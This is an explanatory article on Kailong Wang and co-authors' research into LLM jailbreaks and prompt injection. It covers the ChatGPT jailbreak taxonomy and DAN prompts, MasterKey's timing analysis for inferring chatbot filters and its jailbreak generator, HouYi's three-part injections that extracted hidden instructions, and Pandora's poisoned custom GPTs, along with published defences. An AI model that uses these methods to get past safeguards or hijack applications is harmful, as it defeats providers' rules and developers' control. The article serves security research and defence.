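# Kailong Wang's research on LLM jailbreaks and prompt-injection attacks

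## Who Kailong Wang is and what his research tests

Kailong Wang is a computer scientist at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, China, where he has been an associate professor since 2023. He works on software and artificial intelligence security. Much of his recent research concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is trained on text and produces its answer one small piece at a time. With colleagues in China and Singapore, Wang has studied how people get these systems to give answers their makers forbid, and how outsiders can take over products built on them. He and his co-authors have also looked for faults inside the models. His best-known studies examine systems from 2023 and 2024, when companies had only recently released LLMs to the public.

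### Career and collaborators

Wang earned his first degree, in infocommunication engineering, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2015. He completed a doctorate in computer science at the National University of Singapore in 2022 and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher under Jin Song Dong until 2023. He was also a visiting scholar at the University of Queensland in 2019.

Much of his research is unrelated to language models. In 2024 alone he co-wrote studies of browser extensions that collect more data than they need, file sharing in Google Workspace, and services that ask for excessive permissions when they link one online account to another. In the chatbot papers, the researchers similarly test a product that people already use and count how often it does something it shouldn't.

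His co-authors on the attack papers come mainly from Yang Liu's group at Nanyang and repeatedly include Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and Yuekang Li. At Huazhong, he works most often with Haoyu Wang, who co-authored most of his papers. Haoyu Wang lists their joint review of language models in software engineering under AI security and program analysis.

Kailong Wang is a middle author on the four studies of attacks on deployed systems: an early study of ChatGPT, MasterKey (fourth of nine), HouYi (fourth of nine) and Pandora (third of six). Either Yi Liu or Gelei Deng is first author on each. Wang is a corresponding author on GlitchHunter and GlitchProber, two tools for finding words that a model cannot process properly. In this field the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, while a corresponding author is responsible for the paper and has often supervised it. So the jailbreak and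 injection attacks look like projects of the Singapore group to which Wang contributed, and the work on faulty words looks closer to his own research programme. Author lists are only a rough guide to who did what, since they don't show who had which idea, and the findings belong to the teams.

Wang describes his aim in general terms, as building AI systems and software that are robust, transparent and trustworthy. His views on the risks of AI are known only through papers he co-wrote, so attributing opinions to him also requires caution.

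His papers from 2025 and 2026 examine more closely how the models work. They cover detecting abnormal behaviour from a model's internal states, secrets that code-writing models memorise from their training data, and logical errors in a model's reasoning, which his team looks for with automated theorem provers. Others cover attacks on models that handle images as well as text, and social engineering through augmented reality.

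### What happens to a request

To understand most of this research, a reader needs to know what sits between a user and a model. Suppose a cooking website offers an assistant, and a visitor asks it what to make with leeks and potatoes.

The website's developer has written instructions, which the visitor never sees, for the model to act as a cooking site's assistant, answer only questions about food, and recommend the site's own recipes where it can. The website's software sends these instructions, together with the visitor's question, to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Security researchers call this kind of product an LLM-integrated application.

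The model processes text as a series of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or string of symbols that the model treats as one unit, so "potatoes" might be one token in one model and two in another. The model predicts which token is likely to come next from the tokens so far, adds one, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete.

The developer's rules and the visitor's question reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. This matters a great deal for security because the model can't keep them apart as strictly as an ordinary program can keep commands apart from data. Chat models do receive markers that separate the two, and their makers train them to give the developer's text priority. But the models learn this priority from examples, and learned behaviour can fail on input unlike those examples.

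A safeguard is anything meant to stop a deployed model from giving forbidden output. Before a model is released, safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Many products also add an output filter, a separate check that can block or remove what the model writes. If a user asks for a leek and potato soup recipe, the model answers and the filter lets the answer through.

Suppose a visitor asks the cooking assistant for something the model's provider forbids in every product. Safety training should lead the model to refuse. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets the model to produce the forbidden output despite that training. If the product also has an output filter, the attacker has to get the answer past it too, so the filter can still block the answer after the model has been jailbroken.

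Prompt injection acts earlier, when the website combines its instructions with someone else's text. That text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. For example, a visitor to the cooking site might get the assistant to ignore its rules about food and write a history essay. The essay is harmless, so the model's safety training and the output filter don't stop it, but the website's owner still pays for it and has lost control of the product. The injected text can also come from someone other than the visitor. If the assistant reads recipes from other websites, anyone who writes one of those pages can put instructions in it.

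A jailbreak breaks the model provider's rules about what a model may produce, while a prompt injection breaks the application developer's rules about what the product is for. An attacker can combine them, for instance by planting text that hijacks the application and then instructs the model to produce forbidden content. The distinction still matters because a company can improve its model's refusals a good deal and leave an application built on it just as easy to hijack.

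Someone who tests the cooking assistant from outside can only type questions and read answers. They can't see the hidden instructions, the filter's settings or the numbers inside the model. Testing a system only through its inputs and outputs is called black-box testing. It puts the researcher in the position of a real attacker, and it works on commercial products whose owners would never share the internals. However, it leaves the causes of a result uncertain. When an attack fails, the tester has to infer whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and the company may change the system during the experiment. MasterKey and HouYi tested commercial products this way, whereas GlitchProber needs access to a model's internal values.

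### A review of language models at work in security

Wang also helped write *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024), a long survey of papers on using language models for security tasks, such as finding flaws in code or spotting phishing emails. The first author is Hanxiang Xu of Huazhong. Kailong Wang is one of three corresponding authors, along with Kai Chen and Haoyu Wang, and Yang Liu is a co-author. The team revised the survey until May 2025, and the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* accepted it that September.

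The team first picked 118 relevant papers by hand from leading security and software-engineering venues and from preprints. They chose search terms by counting the words in those papers' titles and abstracts, then used them to search seven databases for work published after 2019. The search returned 47,135 papers, of which 10,302 contained a suitable pair of search terms in the title and abstract. Removing duplicates, short papers and papers from venues outside the chosen list left 622. Three researchers then read the titles and abstracts independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 236.

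In the final round of selection, the team scored each paper from 0 to 2 on five criteria, including study design and the validity of the conclusions, and kept the 151 that scored at least 6 out of 10. They then added 34 more from the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185. About a quarter were preprints. The field is young. One paper dates from 2020, two from 2021, 11 from 2022, 82 from 2023, 83 from 2024 and six from the first months of 2025.

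Xu and colleagues sorted the 185 papers into 29 tasks in five domains.

| Domain | Papers | Most frequent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 119 | Bug repair (32), vulnerability detection (22), vulnerability repair (15) |
| Networks | 26 | Traffic and intrusion detection (10), threat analysis (5) |
| Information and content | 20 | Phishing and scam detection (8), harmful-content detection (8) |
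| Blockchain | 11 | Flaws in smart contracts (10) |
| Hardware | 9 | Repair of hardware vulnerabilities (5) |

The research does emphasize software, but the search method exaggerates how much. Half of the venues that the team searched by hand publish software engineering, and the search terms included "Program Repair" and "Software Bugs". The largest task, bug repair, includes a lot of ordinary debugging that many security specialists would not count as part of their field. The team included it because attackers can exploit some bugs, which is true, but the same reasoning would justify including most of software engineering.

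One tool in the review, LATTE, combines a language model with an analysis of how untrusted data moves through a compiled program. It found 37 new vulnerabilities in real firmware. Another team trained a model on hardware documentation and identified eight security flaws in the design of OpenTitan, a system on a single chip. In other papers, small changes to the names of functions and variables led models to report vulnerabilities that were not there, and models that checked smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) also raised many false alarms. Models could also write phishing emails in bulk, but in one comparison people clicked on them less often than on emails that humans had designed.

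The review does not pool these results into an overall measure of success, which would be hard to do because the papers use different tasks and data. It is more useful for seeing what researchers have studied than for judging how well the models perform. It also reflects the period in which the papers were written. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, appears in 78 of the 185 papers, far more than any of the older models counted.

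The most serious gap the authors name is a shortage of good labelled examples of vulnerabilities, malware and attacks, which means researchers often have to collect or construct their own. Only two of the 185 studies used data from industry, so the published results would give little warning if a tool that did well on a public collection of flawed code did badly on a company's own code. The authors add that test examples may already have been in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

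They also question how well the models generalise to tasks and data unlike those in their training, and they call for more testing across different security tasks. They worry about interpretability too, because a security analyst who receives an alarm wants to know the reason for it, and a model's explanation of its own decision is often made up afterwards. Hardware and blockchain security remain little studied. They did not update all of the text when they revised it. It refers to six domains but lists five, and the chapter on challenges still mentions 118 studies in one place and 21 tasks in another.

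The selection rules exclude papers about the security of the models themselves, which is the subject of Wang's attack research. Xu and colleagues discuss that subject only near the end, in a roadmap for future work. They describe jailbreaking as bypassing safety restrictions and prompt injection as manipulating prompts to cause unintended behaviour. They group both with attacks that exploit the way a model processes instructions, and put weaknesses in the surrounding software, such as faulty plugins, in a separate group. By these definitions, nearly every jailbreak is also a prompt injection, so it helps to ask whose rules an attack breaks.

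The roadmap suggests defences at several stages. Developers can clean the training data and train the model on hostile examples. Once the model is in use, they can screen incoming instructions, watch for misuse and check the model's answers. The roadmap does not test these measures against one another. Its boldest idea is that models might one day find their own weaknesses and write patches for their underlying code. It is hard to see how this would help against a jailbreak, because a model's refusals depend on numbers it learned in training rather than on a faulty line of code that could be patched.

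## Jailbreaks of chatbots: the ChatGPT study and MasterKey

By early 2023, people were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on public websites. Many were reusable scripts with a gap where anyone could paste a forbidden question. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023), which Wang co-authored, collected 78 of these scripts and measured how often they worked. The team posted the study in May 2023 and revised it in March 2024.

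### Seventy-eight jailbreaks from the web

The prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a website that claimed to have the largest collection of its kind. Three authors sorted them independently, starting from eight categories in an existing guide. They compared results, revised the categories and sorted again until they agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types.

Pretending prompts change the setting of the conversation, for example by giving the model a character to play, but still ask the forbidden question. Attention-shifting prompts give the model a different job, such as translating a passage or continuing a story, and the model gives the forbidden answer while doing it. Privilege-escalation prompts claim to put the model in a mode where its rules don't apply. A prompt can belong to several types. Of the 78 prompts, 76 used pretending, 14 used privilege escalation and five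 used attention shifting. The authors think pretending is so common because it is easy, whereas a translation trick requires some knowledge of two languages.

The team took eight prohibited uses from OpenAI's policy and wrote five questions for each. They put every question into every jailbreak and sent each resulting prompt five times to both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, two models behind ChatGPT. The 31,200 queries cost about $400. The team read the answers and judged whether each one broke the policy.

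GPT-3.5 gave prohibited content in 13,603 of 15,600 jailbreak attempts (87.2%) and GPT-4 in 11,638 (74.6%). The paper's text gives 87.2% as GPT-4's rate, but the counts show it is GPT-3.5's. Both rates include two uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, where the models answered every question even without a jailbreak. Without those two, the rates are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4. When the team asked GPT-4 the remaining questions without a jailbreak, it gave prohibited content in only eight of 150 attempts, or about 5%, compared with 66.1% with one. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on harmful content such as harassment and incitement to violence, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 73.4% to 45.2%.

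The paper's introduction also states, as written, that 86.3% of the 40 questions tested, which it calls "real-world scenarios", could jailbreak the models. This figure is easy to mistake for the overall success rate, which was 80.9% across all 31,200 queries. No whole number of the 40 questions or the 78 prompts gives 86.3%, and the figure matches none of the paper's tables.

Liu and colleagues reported success rates by pattern rather than by type. The three privilege-escalation patterns succeeded between 85% and 93.5% of the time, the three pretending patterns between 87.4% and 92.8%, and the four attention-shifting patterns between 69% and 89.5%. The weakest pattern had the model work out what a computer program would print. ChatGPT sometimes explained the program without answering the forbidden question.

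The evidence for this ranking is weak. The top pattern's rank is based on two prompts and the translation pattern's on one, and because most prompts mix patterns, it is hard to tell which pattern made a prompt succeed. The counts also don't match either model's totals. Role-play prompts alone have 1,519 successes on adult content, more than all 78 prompts achieved on GPT-4, while the counts for unlicensed professional advice are too low to be GPT-3.5's.

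The study also shows how quickly a jailbreak could stop working. "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a famous family of prompts, told ChatGPT to act as a chatbot without restrictions. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, from March 2023, succeeded in all 200. The authors attribute the difference to OpenAI learning to block the older wording and users rewriting it.

In July 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues, with Wang as last author, published a workshop version, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. It compared earlier and later releases of both models, doubling the number of queries to 62,400. On the later releases, the same 78 jailbreaks succeeded 53.08% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 30.20% with GPT-4. Prompts that simulate a jailbreak had been the most successful in the first study but were now the least successful on GPT-4, at 19%. The later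 models also refused direct questions about political campaigning, though they still answered every question about government decisions.

OpenAI's safeguards improved, but the jailbreaks had been on a public website for months, where OpenAI could find them and train against them. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how well the later models would have resisted new jailbreaks.

### What companies banned and what they blocked

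Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to other companies' chatbots in *MASTERKEY*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference. They first compared four providers' rules with what the chatbots actually refused, using five questions in each of ten categories.

OpenAI, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's Ernie all banned and blocked illegal uses, harmful or abusive content, adult content and violations of privacy. In other categories, what the chatbots blocked did not always match the written rules. OpenAI banned political campaigning and high-risk government decision-making, but its chatbot answered questions about both. Bard and Bing Chat did not enforce their bans on misleading content. Ernie blocked political campaigning, although its published policy didn't mention it. The test used only five questions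 per category, but unenforced bans matter when counting jailbreaks, because an answer the chatbot would have given anyway shouldn't count as a successful attack. For the rest of the study, the team used only the four categories that every provider enforced.

They then tried 85 existing jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat, replacing names such as "ChatGPT" where necessary. Their main measure was the query success rate, the share of attack queries that succeeded. It was 21.12% on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat.

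The design as described would have taken 68,000 queries, or 4,250 for each pair of chatbot and category, but the reported percentages only make sense with 1,700 per pair. Either way, the contrast between ChatGPT and the other two chatbots remains.

The rates for OpenAI's models are also far below those in the first ChatGPT study. The prompts and questions differed somewhat, and the first study included categories that OpenAI didn't enforce, but updates to ChatGPT probably explain much of the drop.

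### Inferring a hidden filter from response times

Bard and Bing Chat gave no reason when they refused, so the team timed the refusals for clues. The idea comes from an old attack on websites, in which an attacker who can't see a database's answers tells it to pause if a guess is correct, then times the reply. A chatbot writes one token at a time, so the time before a refusal roughly shows how much it had written when something interrupted it.

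Deng and colleagues first checked that the chatbots took longer to produce longer answers. Bard needed 3.3 seconds on average when asked for 50 tokens and 8.5 seconds when asked for 200. The correlation between length and time ranged from 0.84 on GPT-4 to 0.47 on Bing Chat. The researchers call the relationship strong on every chatbot, which overstates the Bing Chat result, but it was strong enough to reveal large differences.

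They then asked Bard and Bing Chat a harmless question followed by a forbidden one. The response took about as long as two harmless answers, whereas a filter that checked the user's message would have rejected it immediately. The times differed significantly from the two-answer baseline in three of the eight comparisons (two chatbots, four answer lengths), but all three were slower, and an input filter would have made them faster.

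Next they put the forbidden question first. Bard now took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, against a baseline of 3.4 to 10.5, and Bing Chat took 4.4 to 4.9 seconds, against 10.1 to 20.2. The order shouldn't have mattered much if the services checked only finished answers, so the team concluded that both checked the output while the model was writing it.

The early stopping is clear, but its cause is less clear, because a model with good safety training can also write a quick one-line refusal by itself. The evidence against an input filter is better. Both chatbots answered a question that mentioned pornography but called only for a yes or no. Still, a filter set to catch only more serious requests would have let that question through.

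The last test looked for a filter that matches banned words. The researchers told the chatbot to include a banned word at a chosen point in its answer. If a filter stopped the answer there, the response should take about as long as an ordinary answer that ends at that point. The team compared the two times using z-scores, which express a difference relative to random variation, and p-values, which give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

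The team averaged the z-scores and p-values from the eight comparisons, got -2.45 and 0.07, and concluded that the difference was not significant. This is a mistake because an average of p-values is not a p-value for the whole experiment, and averaging z-scores lets fast and slow results cancel out. Seven of the eight comparisons differ significantly on their own, and the average p-value reaches 0.07 only because the eighth is 0.56. Even a proper test that found no significant difference would not have shown that the times were equal.

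The raw times fit the authors' theory better. Responses took longer when the banned word came later, and on Bing Chat they took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds longer than predicted. A word filter with a short delay would produce similar times, and a filter that judges the meaning of the text might too. The authors concluded that the chatbots used both kinds of filter, but none of their tests distinguishes between the two.

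They used the theory to write a jailbreak that also asked the model to disguise its answer so that a word filter would miss it. It worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat. Ordinary jailbreaks almost never worked on Bard or Bing Chat, so this result supports the theory, though one prompt is a weak test.

### A model that writes jailbreaks

The team then built a generator by training Vicuna-13B, an open model, on past jailbreaks and rewarding it for rewrites that succeeded across questions and chatbots. It produced ten variants of each of the 85 existing prompts. For comparison, the team had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an unmodified Vicuna do the same. The researchers tested the variants with 20 forbidden questions, making 272,000 queries in total. That number is consistent with four generators and four target chatbots, which would mean 68,000 queries used MasterKey's prompts.

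The paper's headline result is that MasterKey's prompts succeeded 21.58% of the time, against 7.33% for the originals. Both numbers are averages over four very different chatbots. Averaging the four categories for each chatbot gives the following query success rates:

| Chatbot | Original prompts | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
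| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Average | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

The average success rate of 21.6% overstates the danger to three of the four chatbots. The rate was roughly twice that for GPT-3.5 and about 14% for the others. Compared with the original prompts, MasterKey doubled the success rate on OpenAI's models and raised it from almost zero to about one in seven on Bard and Bing Chat. Wang and his co-authors believed they were the first to report jailbreaking either Bard or Bing Chat.

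Some of that gain may come from the disguised output, since the training data included the team's handwritten jailbreak. The team tested one version of the generator without fine-tuning and another without rewards, and both did worse. They did not test a version without the disguise, so it is unclear how much their theory about the filters contributed.

They also report that 26.05% of the generated prompts succeeded at least once. This seems to be an average over the four chatbots. If so, a prompt that worked at all on a chatbot worked on about five in six queries, and an attacker who can try a few dozen prompts and keep the best one would do much better than the average success rate.

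The team also ran a small test on Ernie, which it had left out of the main experiment because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. It translated 20 of the prompts and the 20 questions into Chinese, and 6.45% of attempts succeeded. The attack evidently can work after translation, but the sample is too small to rank Ernie against the other chatbots.

All of these experiments counted an attempt to answer the forbidden question as a success, without checking whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm. This is a reasonable way to test whether a safeguard held, and the team probably could not have verified the answers at this scale. But a confident, nonsensical answer to a dangerous question counts as a full success, so the rates measure how often the chatbots failed to refuse and probably overstate the harm. Pandora, a later study by several of the same authors,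 used a stricter criterion.

### Defences then and since

Deng and colleagues reported their results to the companies and recommended stronger safety training, screening of users' messages, and filters that consider context to catch disguised answers. They also recommended that companies regularly run automated attacks on their own chatbots. The earlier ChatGPT study had proposed similar checks on inputs and outputs. Neither team tested its proposals, so the papers don't show how much each would help or how many harmless requests it would block.

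Anthropic has since tested filters on its chatbot, Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to screen the user's message and to check the answer as Claude wrote it. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a single jailbreak that worked on most of the forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a revised version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and using 23.7% more computing power. The filters covered a narrow range of dangerous subjects, mainly weapons, so the result doesn't mean that Claude became equally hard to jailbreak on other subjects.

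In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute said it had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later. This search time is a better measure of progress than the success rate of old prompts, because the experts could adapt to the new defences. The increase also suggests that the best safeguards now stop casual users, such as those who copied DAN from a website, while a skilled and patient attacker can still get through.

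However, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences, cite studies reporting success rates above 90% on GPT-4, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is a current model. The reviewers also warn that researchers define success in incompatible ways, which makes their rates hard to compare. The two studies by Wang's co-authors illustrate this problem. The supply of jailbreaks has grown, from 78 prompts in the 2023 study to 445,752 unique entries in the reviewers' collection. Newer attacks may spread a request over several turns of conversation, or use another model to search for wording that works.

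The taxonomy from the ChatGPT study is still in use, but Zhou, Sun and Meng raise a fair objection to it in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a 2026 survey of 43 jailbreak methods that includes MasterKey. They argue that types such as pretending describe how an attack works but not why it succeeds, so they sort attacks by the weakness involved. Safety training may not have covered a rare language or an unusual format, or the model may have learned human habits, such as staying in a role, that an attacker can exploit. A long prompt can draw the model's attention away from the harmful part. A model that has begun to comply also tends to continue, because it does not reconsider what it has written.

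This is more useful to a defender because each weakness suggests a remedy. For instance, training on more languages should help with the first weakness, and checking the finished answer should help with the last. Such a scheme would have been difficult to build in 2023 from black-box tests of ChatGPT alone.

Wang's later work on jailbreaks has mostly moved away from prompts typed into a chat window. Pandora hides the attack in documents that a custom chatbot retrieves, and JailMine manipulates an open model's scores for possible next tokens.

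## Attacks on applications built on models: HouYi and Pandora

By mid-2023, many companies had built products on models such as GPT-3.5. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested how easily a user could take over one of these products. They first tried published injections, most of which failed, and then built a tool called HouYi to get around the obstacles they had found.

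### Why the known injections failed

The team took ten commercial applications from Supertools, a directory of AI products: two each of chatbots, code assistants, writing assistants, business-analysis tools and product-description generators. They tried three known techniques on each application: adding a command to the input, adding special characters such as line breaks, and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. With each technique, they asked the application to print a set phrase, name the capital of the United States or reveal its hidden instructions, making five attempts at each.

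None of the ten applications revealed its instructions. The two chatbots answered the simple requests every time, but chatbots are meant to answer questions. One code assistant printed the phrase in four of five attempts, inside web-page code, which is also close to its normal job. The paper's introduction reports partial successes on two of the ten applications, but its results table lists three.

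The main obstacle was that many applications treat the user's text as data to analyse. DecisionAI, an alias for one of the business tools, rewords a decision the user is considering and lists its pros and cons. When the researchers typed in a command, the tool analysed it instead of following it.

Format rules and time limits also hindered the attacks. Some applications display only output with the expected structure, so the web page could show nothing unusual even when the model followed the attacker's instructions. Others work in several steps with a time limit for each, and a hijacked answer can take too long to generate. DecisionAI once stalled and returned a server error, but still used up one of the researchers' credits.

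### An idea from SQL injection

To stop the model from treating their commands as data, the team borrowed an idea from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor types between two quotation marks in an SQL command. If the visitor includes a quotation mark in the name, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and may run the rest of the text as a command.

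Liu and colleagues reasoned that a prompt injection needs something like that closing quotation mark. Telling a model to ignore its instructions was too weak, because the application's own instructions supplied so much context about its task. A HouYi input therefore has three parts. The first is ordinary-looking text that suits the application, so that the output still passes any format rules. The second is a break that makes the model treat the application's task as finished. The third is the attacker's request, worded to fit the application's limits on format and length.

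HouYi uses a language model to put these parts together. The model infers the likely purpose of the hidden instructions from sample questions and the application's answers, then writes a break to match. HouYi then uses GPT-3.5 to judge whether the application's response shows a successful attack. If not, it changes the input and tries again.

The team also tested three kinds of break separately: special characters, a change of language, and a sentence that ends the application's task. Special characters alone exposed the fewest vulnerable applications and closing sentences the most, though a change of language worked on one application where the other two failed. So a developer who only strips special characters from users' input blocks the least effective of the three.

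The comparison with SQL injection explains the attack well but can mislead developers about how to fix it. They can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no such separation, so there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

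### Thirty-one of 36 applications

For the main test, the team added 26 more applications from the same directory and used HouYi to try to make each application do five things: reveal its hidden instructions, write unrelated code, add a set phrase to its answer, write a spam email, and try to get users to give their age. The researchers ran each attack five times and checked the results by hand. HouYi succeeded on 31 of the 36 applications (86.1%). Ten vendors confirmed the problem, including Notion, whose workspace software had more than 20 million users.

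The team called an application vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded, but this lenient standard made little difference. In 27 of the 31 applications, every attempt succeeded for every goal that applied, and even against the most resistant, a travel planner, 10 of 20 attempts succeeded. More seriously, HouYi could keep revising its input until something worked, and the paper doesn't report how many failures came first. A company that watched for repeated odd requests might have stopped an attacker during that search.

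It is also debatable whether all 31 were really hijacked. In the pilot, the team dismissed the two chatbots' answers as normal behaviour, but it counted both as vulnerable in the main test, where neither revealed any hidden instructions. Excluding them hardly changes the overall rate, which becomes 29 of 34, or 85%. But the targets also included an AI companion and an application for conversation on any topic, and it isn't obvious that either does anything improper by writing a short program at a user's request.

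The 13 applications that revealed their hidden instructions are better evidence, since no application is meant to do that. A model can invent instructions when asked for them, so the vendors' replies matter, and the vendors of nine of the 13 confirmed the vulnerability. For the other 18 vulnerable applications, the team marked the goal of extracting hidden instructions as not applicable. The team suggests that some of these applications had no hidden instructions of the usual kind, but it could not check this from outside.

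One of the 13 was Writesonic, a writing assistant with over 200,000 active users. Its leaked instructions were to stay positive about the company and present its products as the best choice. Writesonic's developers confirmed the leak. The team used the leaked text to build a copy of the application and found that the two gave very similar answers. However, the only test question they quote is what the capital of the United States is, and almost any assistant would answer that the same way.

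Five applications resisted every attack. According to the authors, three of them used models specialised for a narrow task, such as generating stories. A fourth, a learning game, processed the model's output several times before showing it to the user. The fifth produced guided meditations and converted the model's text to speech, and the authors imply that a more carefully designed input might have worked on it.

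The team estimated what an attack could cost Parea, a free tool that improves people's prompts. An attacker could send unrelated requests through Parea to GPT-3.5, and Parea would pay for them. Assuming 90,000 tokens a minute at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the team put the cost at $0.18 a minute, or $259.20 a day.

The authors took the 90,000 tokens from OpenAI's rate limits and had not observed abuse on that scale, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They also warn of losses in the millions of dollars. The owners of all 31 applications would together lose about $2.9 million if attackers ran every application at this rate for a year, and a developer who capped each user's usage would lose far less.

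### Testing the defences

Liu and colleagues also tested HouYi against six defences that practitioners had proposed. Four rearrange the prompt by putting the application's instructions after the user's text, repeating them on both sides of it, or enclosing the text in random characters or labelled tags. Another warns the model about possible attacks in the user's text, and the last uses a separate model to screen the input. Liu and colleagues report that HouYi could get past all six, but they give no figures, so readers can't tell how many attacks each defence stopped.

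dblp's *Kailong Wang 0001*, a bibliography page last updated in October 2025, lists the HouYi paper only as a preprint. It has been influential all the same. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a recent benchmark of prompt injection against models and agents, still cites it, and other researchers have used a version of the tool to test a defence.

That defence, JATMO, takes a model that has not been trained to follow instructions and trains it for a single task. In principle, such a model should treat an injected command as more text to process. The HouYi paper gives a similar explanation for three of the five applications that resisted its attack. Suri and McCrae (2025) tested the idea in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They trained three small open models to summarise reviews of beauty products, and trained GPT-3.5 on the same data for comparison. They then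 attacked each model with a modified HouYi, using 72 inputs meant to make it add a set word to its summary and 72 meant to make it give the date.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, one task only | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, one task only | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 4B, one task only | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0.88 |

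The specialised models were much harder to hijack, which supports the earlier explanation, but they were not immune. Suri and McCrae also conclude that models which do the task better are easier to hijack, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so its own summaries were bound to overlap with them more. The remaining evidence comes from three small models, and some of their resistance may come from being bad at following any request.

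In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of leaked instructions, which often contain developers' secrets. They built an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds, and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in separate application code, which checked each response against fixed rules before the user saw it and let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

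Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences, and the paper recommends using tools of this kind. Still, the result makes sense, because an attacker's prompt can't change a fixed rule. The method suits secrets particularly well, since the developer knows in advance what the application must not reveal. It would be much harder to write a rule that recognises every essay a cooking assistant shouldn't write.

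In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested other defences using attacks adapted to each one and a wider range of tasks, and found the defences less successful than their developers had reported. They also argue that a test should check whether a defence damages the model's ordinary abilities. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, measures both the attack success rate and how well the model still does its intended task, neither of which was measured in HouYi's test of six defences.

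### Pandora and retrieved documents

In a HouYi attack, the attacker types the whole prompt into the application. In the short workshop paper *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead put forbidden material in documents and had the model retrieve it.

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches passages from documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. For example, a support chatbot might use RAG to consult the current product manual. To choose the passages, the software splits the documents into segments and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's question in the same way and picks the segments whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

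OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and files, work roughly like this. Deng and colleagues built four, one for each forbidden category they had used in MasterKey, and gave each one documents containing forbidden material. They planned 100 tests per category, asking ten questions ten times each, although elsewhere they mention five rounds. OpenAI allowed only 40 queries every three hours, which kept the experiment small. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if it was relevant and gave detailed instructions or explanations.

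The custom GPTs gave forbidden answers 64.3% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. When the team put the questions directly to ChatGPT, the rates were 3.0% and 1.0%. With GPT-4, the attack worked best for privacy violations (56%) and worst for adult content (19%). The GPT-4 results are more relevant because published custom GPTs ran on GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 was available only during design.

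The gap is large, but the experiment can't show how much of it was due to retrieval, because the custom GPTs had both the attacker's instructions and the documents, while ChatGPT had neither. The team could have separated their effects by testing a custom GPT with the same instructions and no documents, or by pasting the same documents into an ordinary chat.

In Deng and colleagues' test of "RAG poisoning", the attacker built the custom GPT and supplied the harmful documents, although the name suggests an outsider corrupting a company's files. The results are evidence that OpenAI's checks on uploaded and retrieved text were weak, but they don't show that anyone could get such text into somebody else's system. The attacker also gained less than in an ordinary jailbreak, because they had already collected much of the forbidden material. The greater risk is that the attacker could share the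 finished GPT with people who don't know how to jailbreak a model.

### When an agent reads the attacker's text

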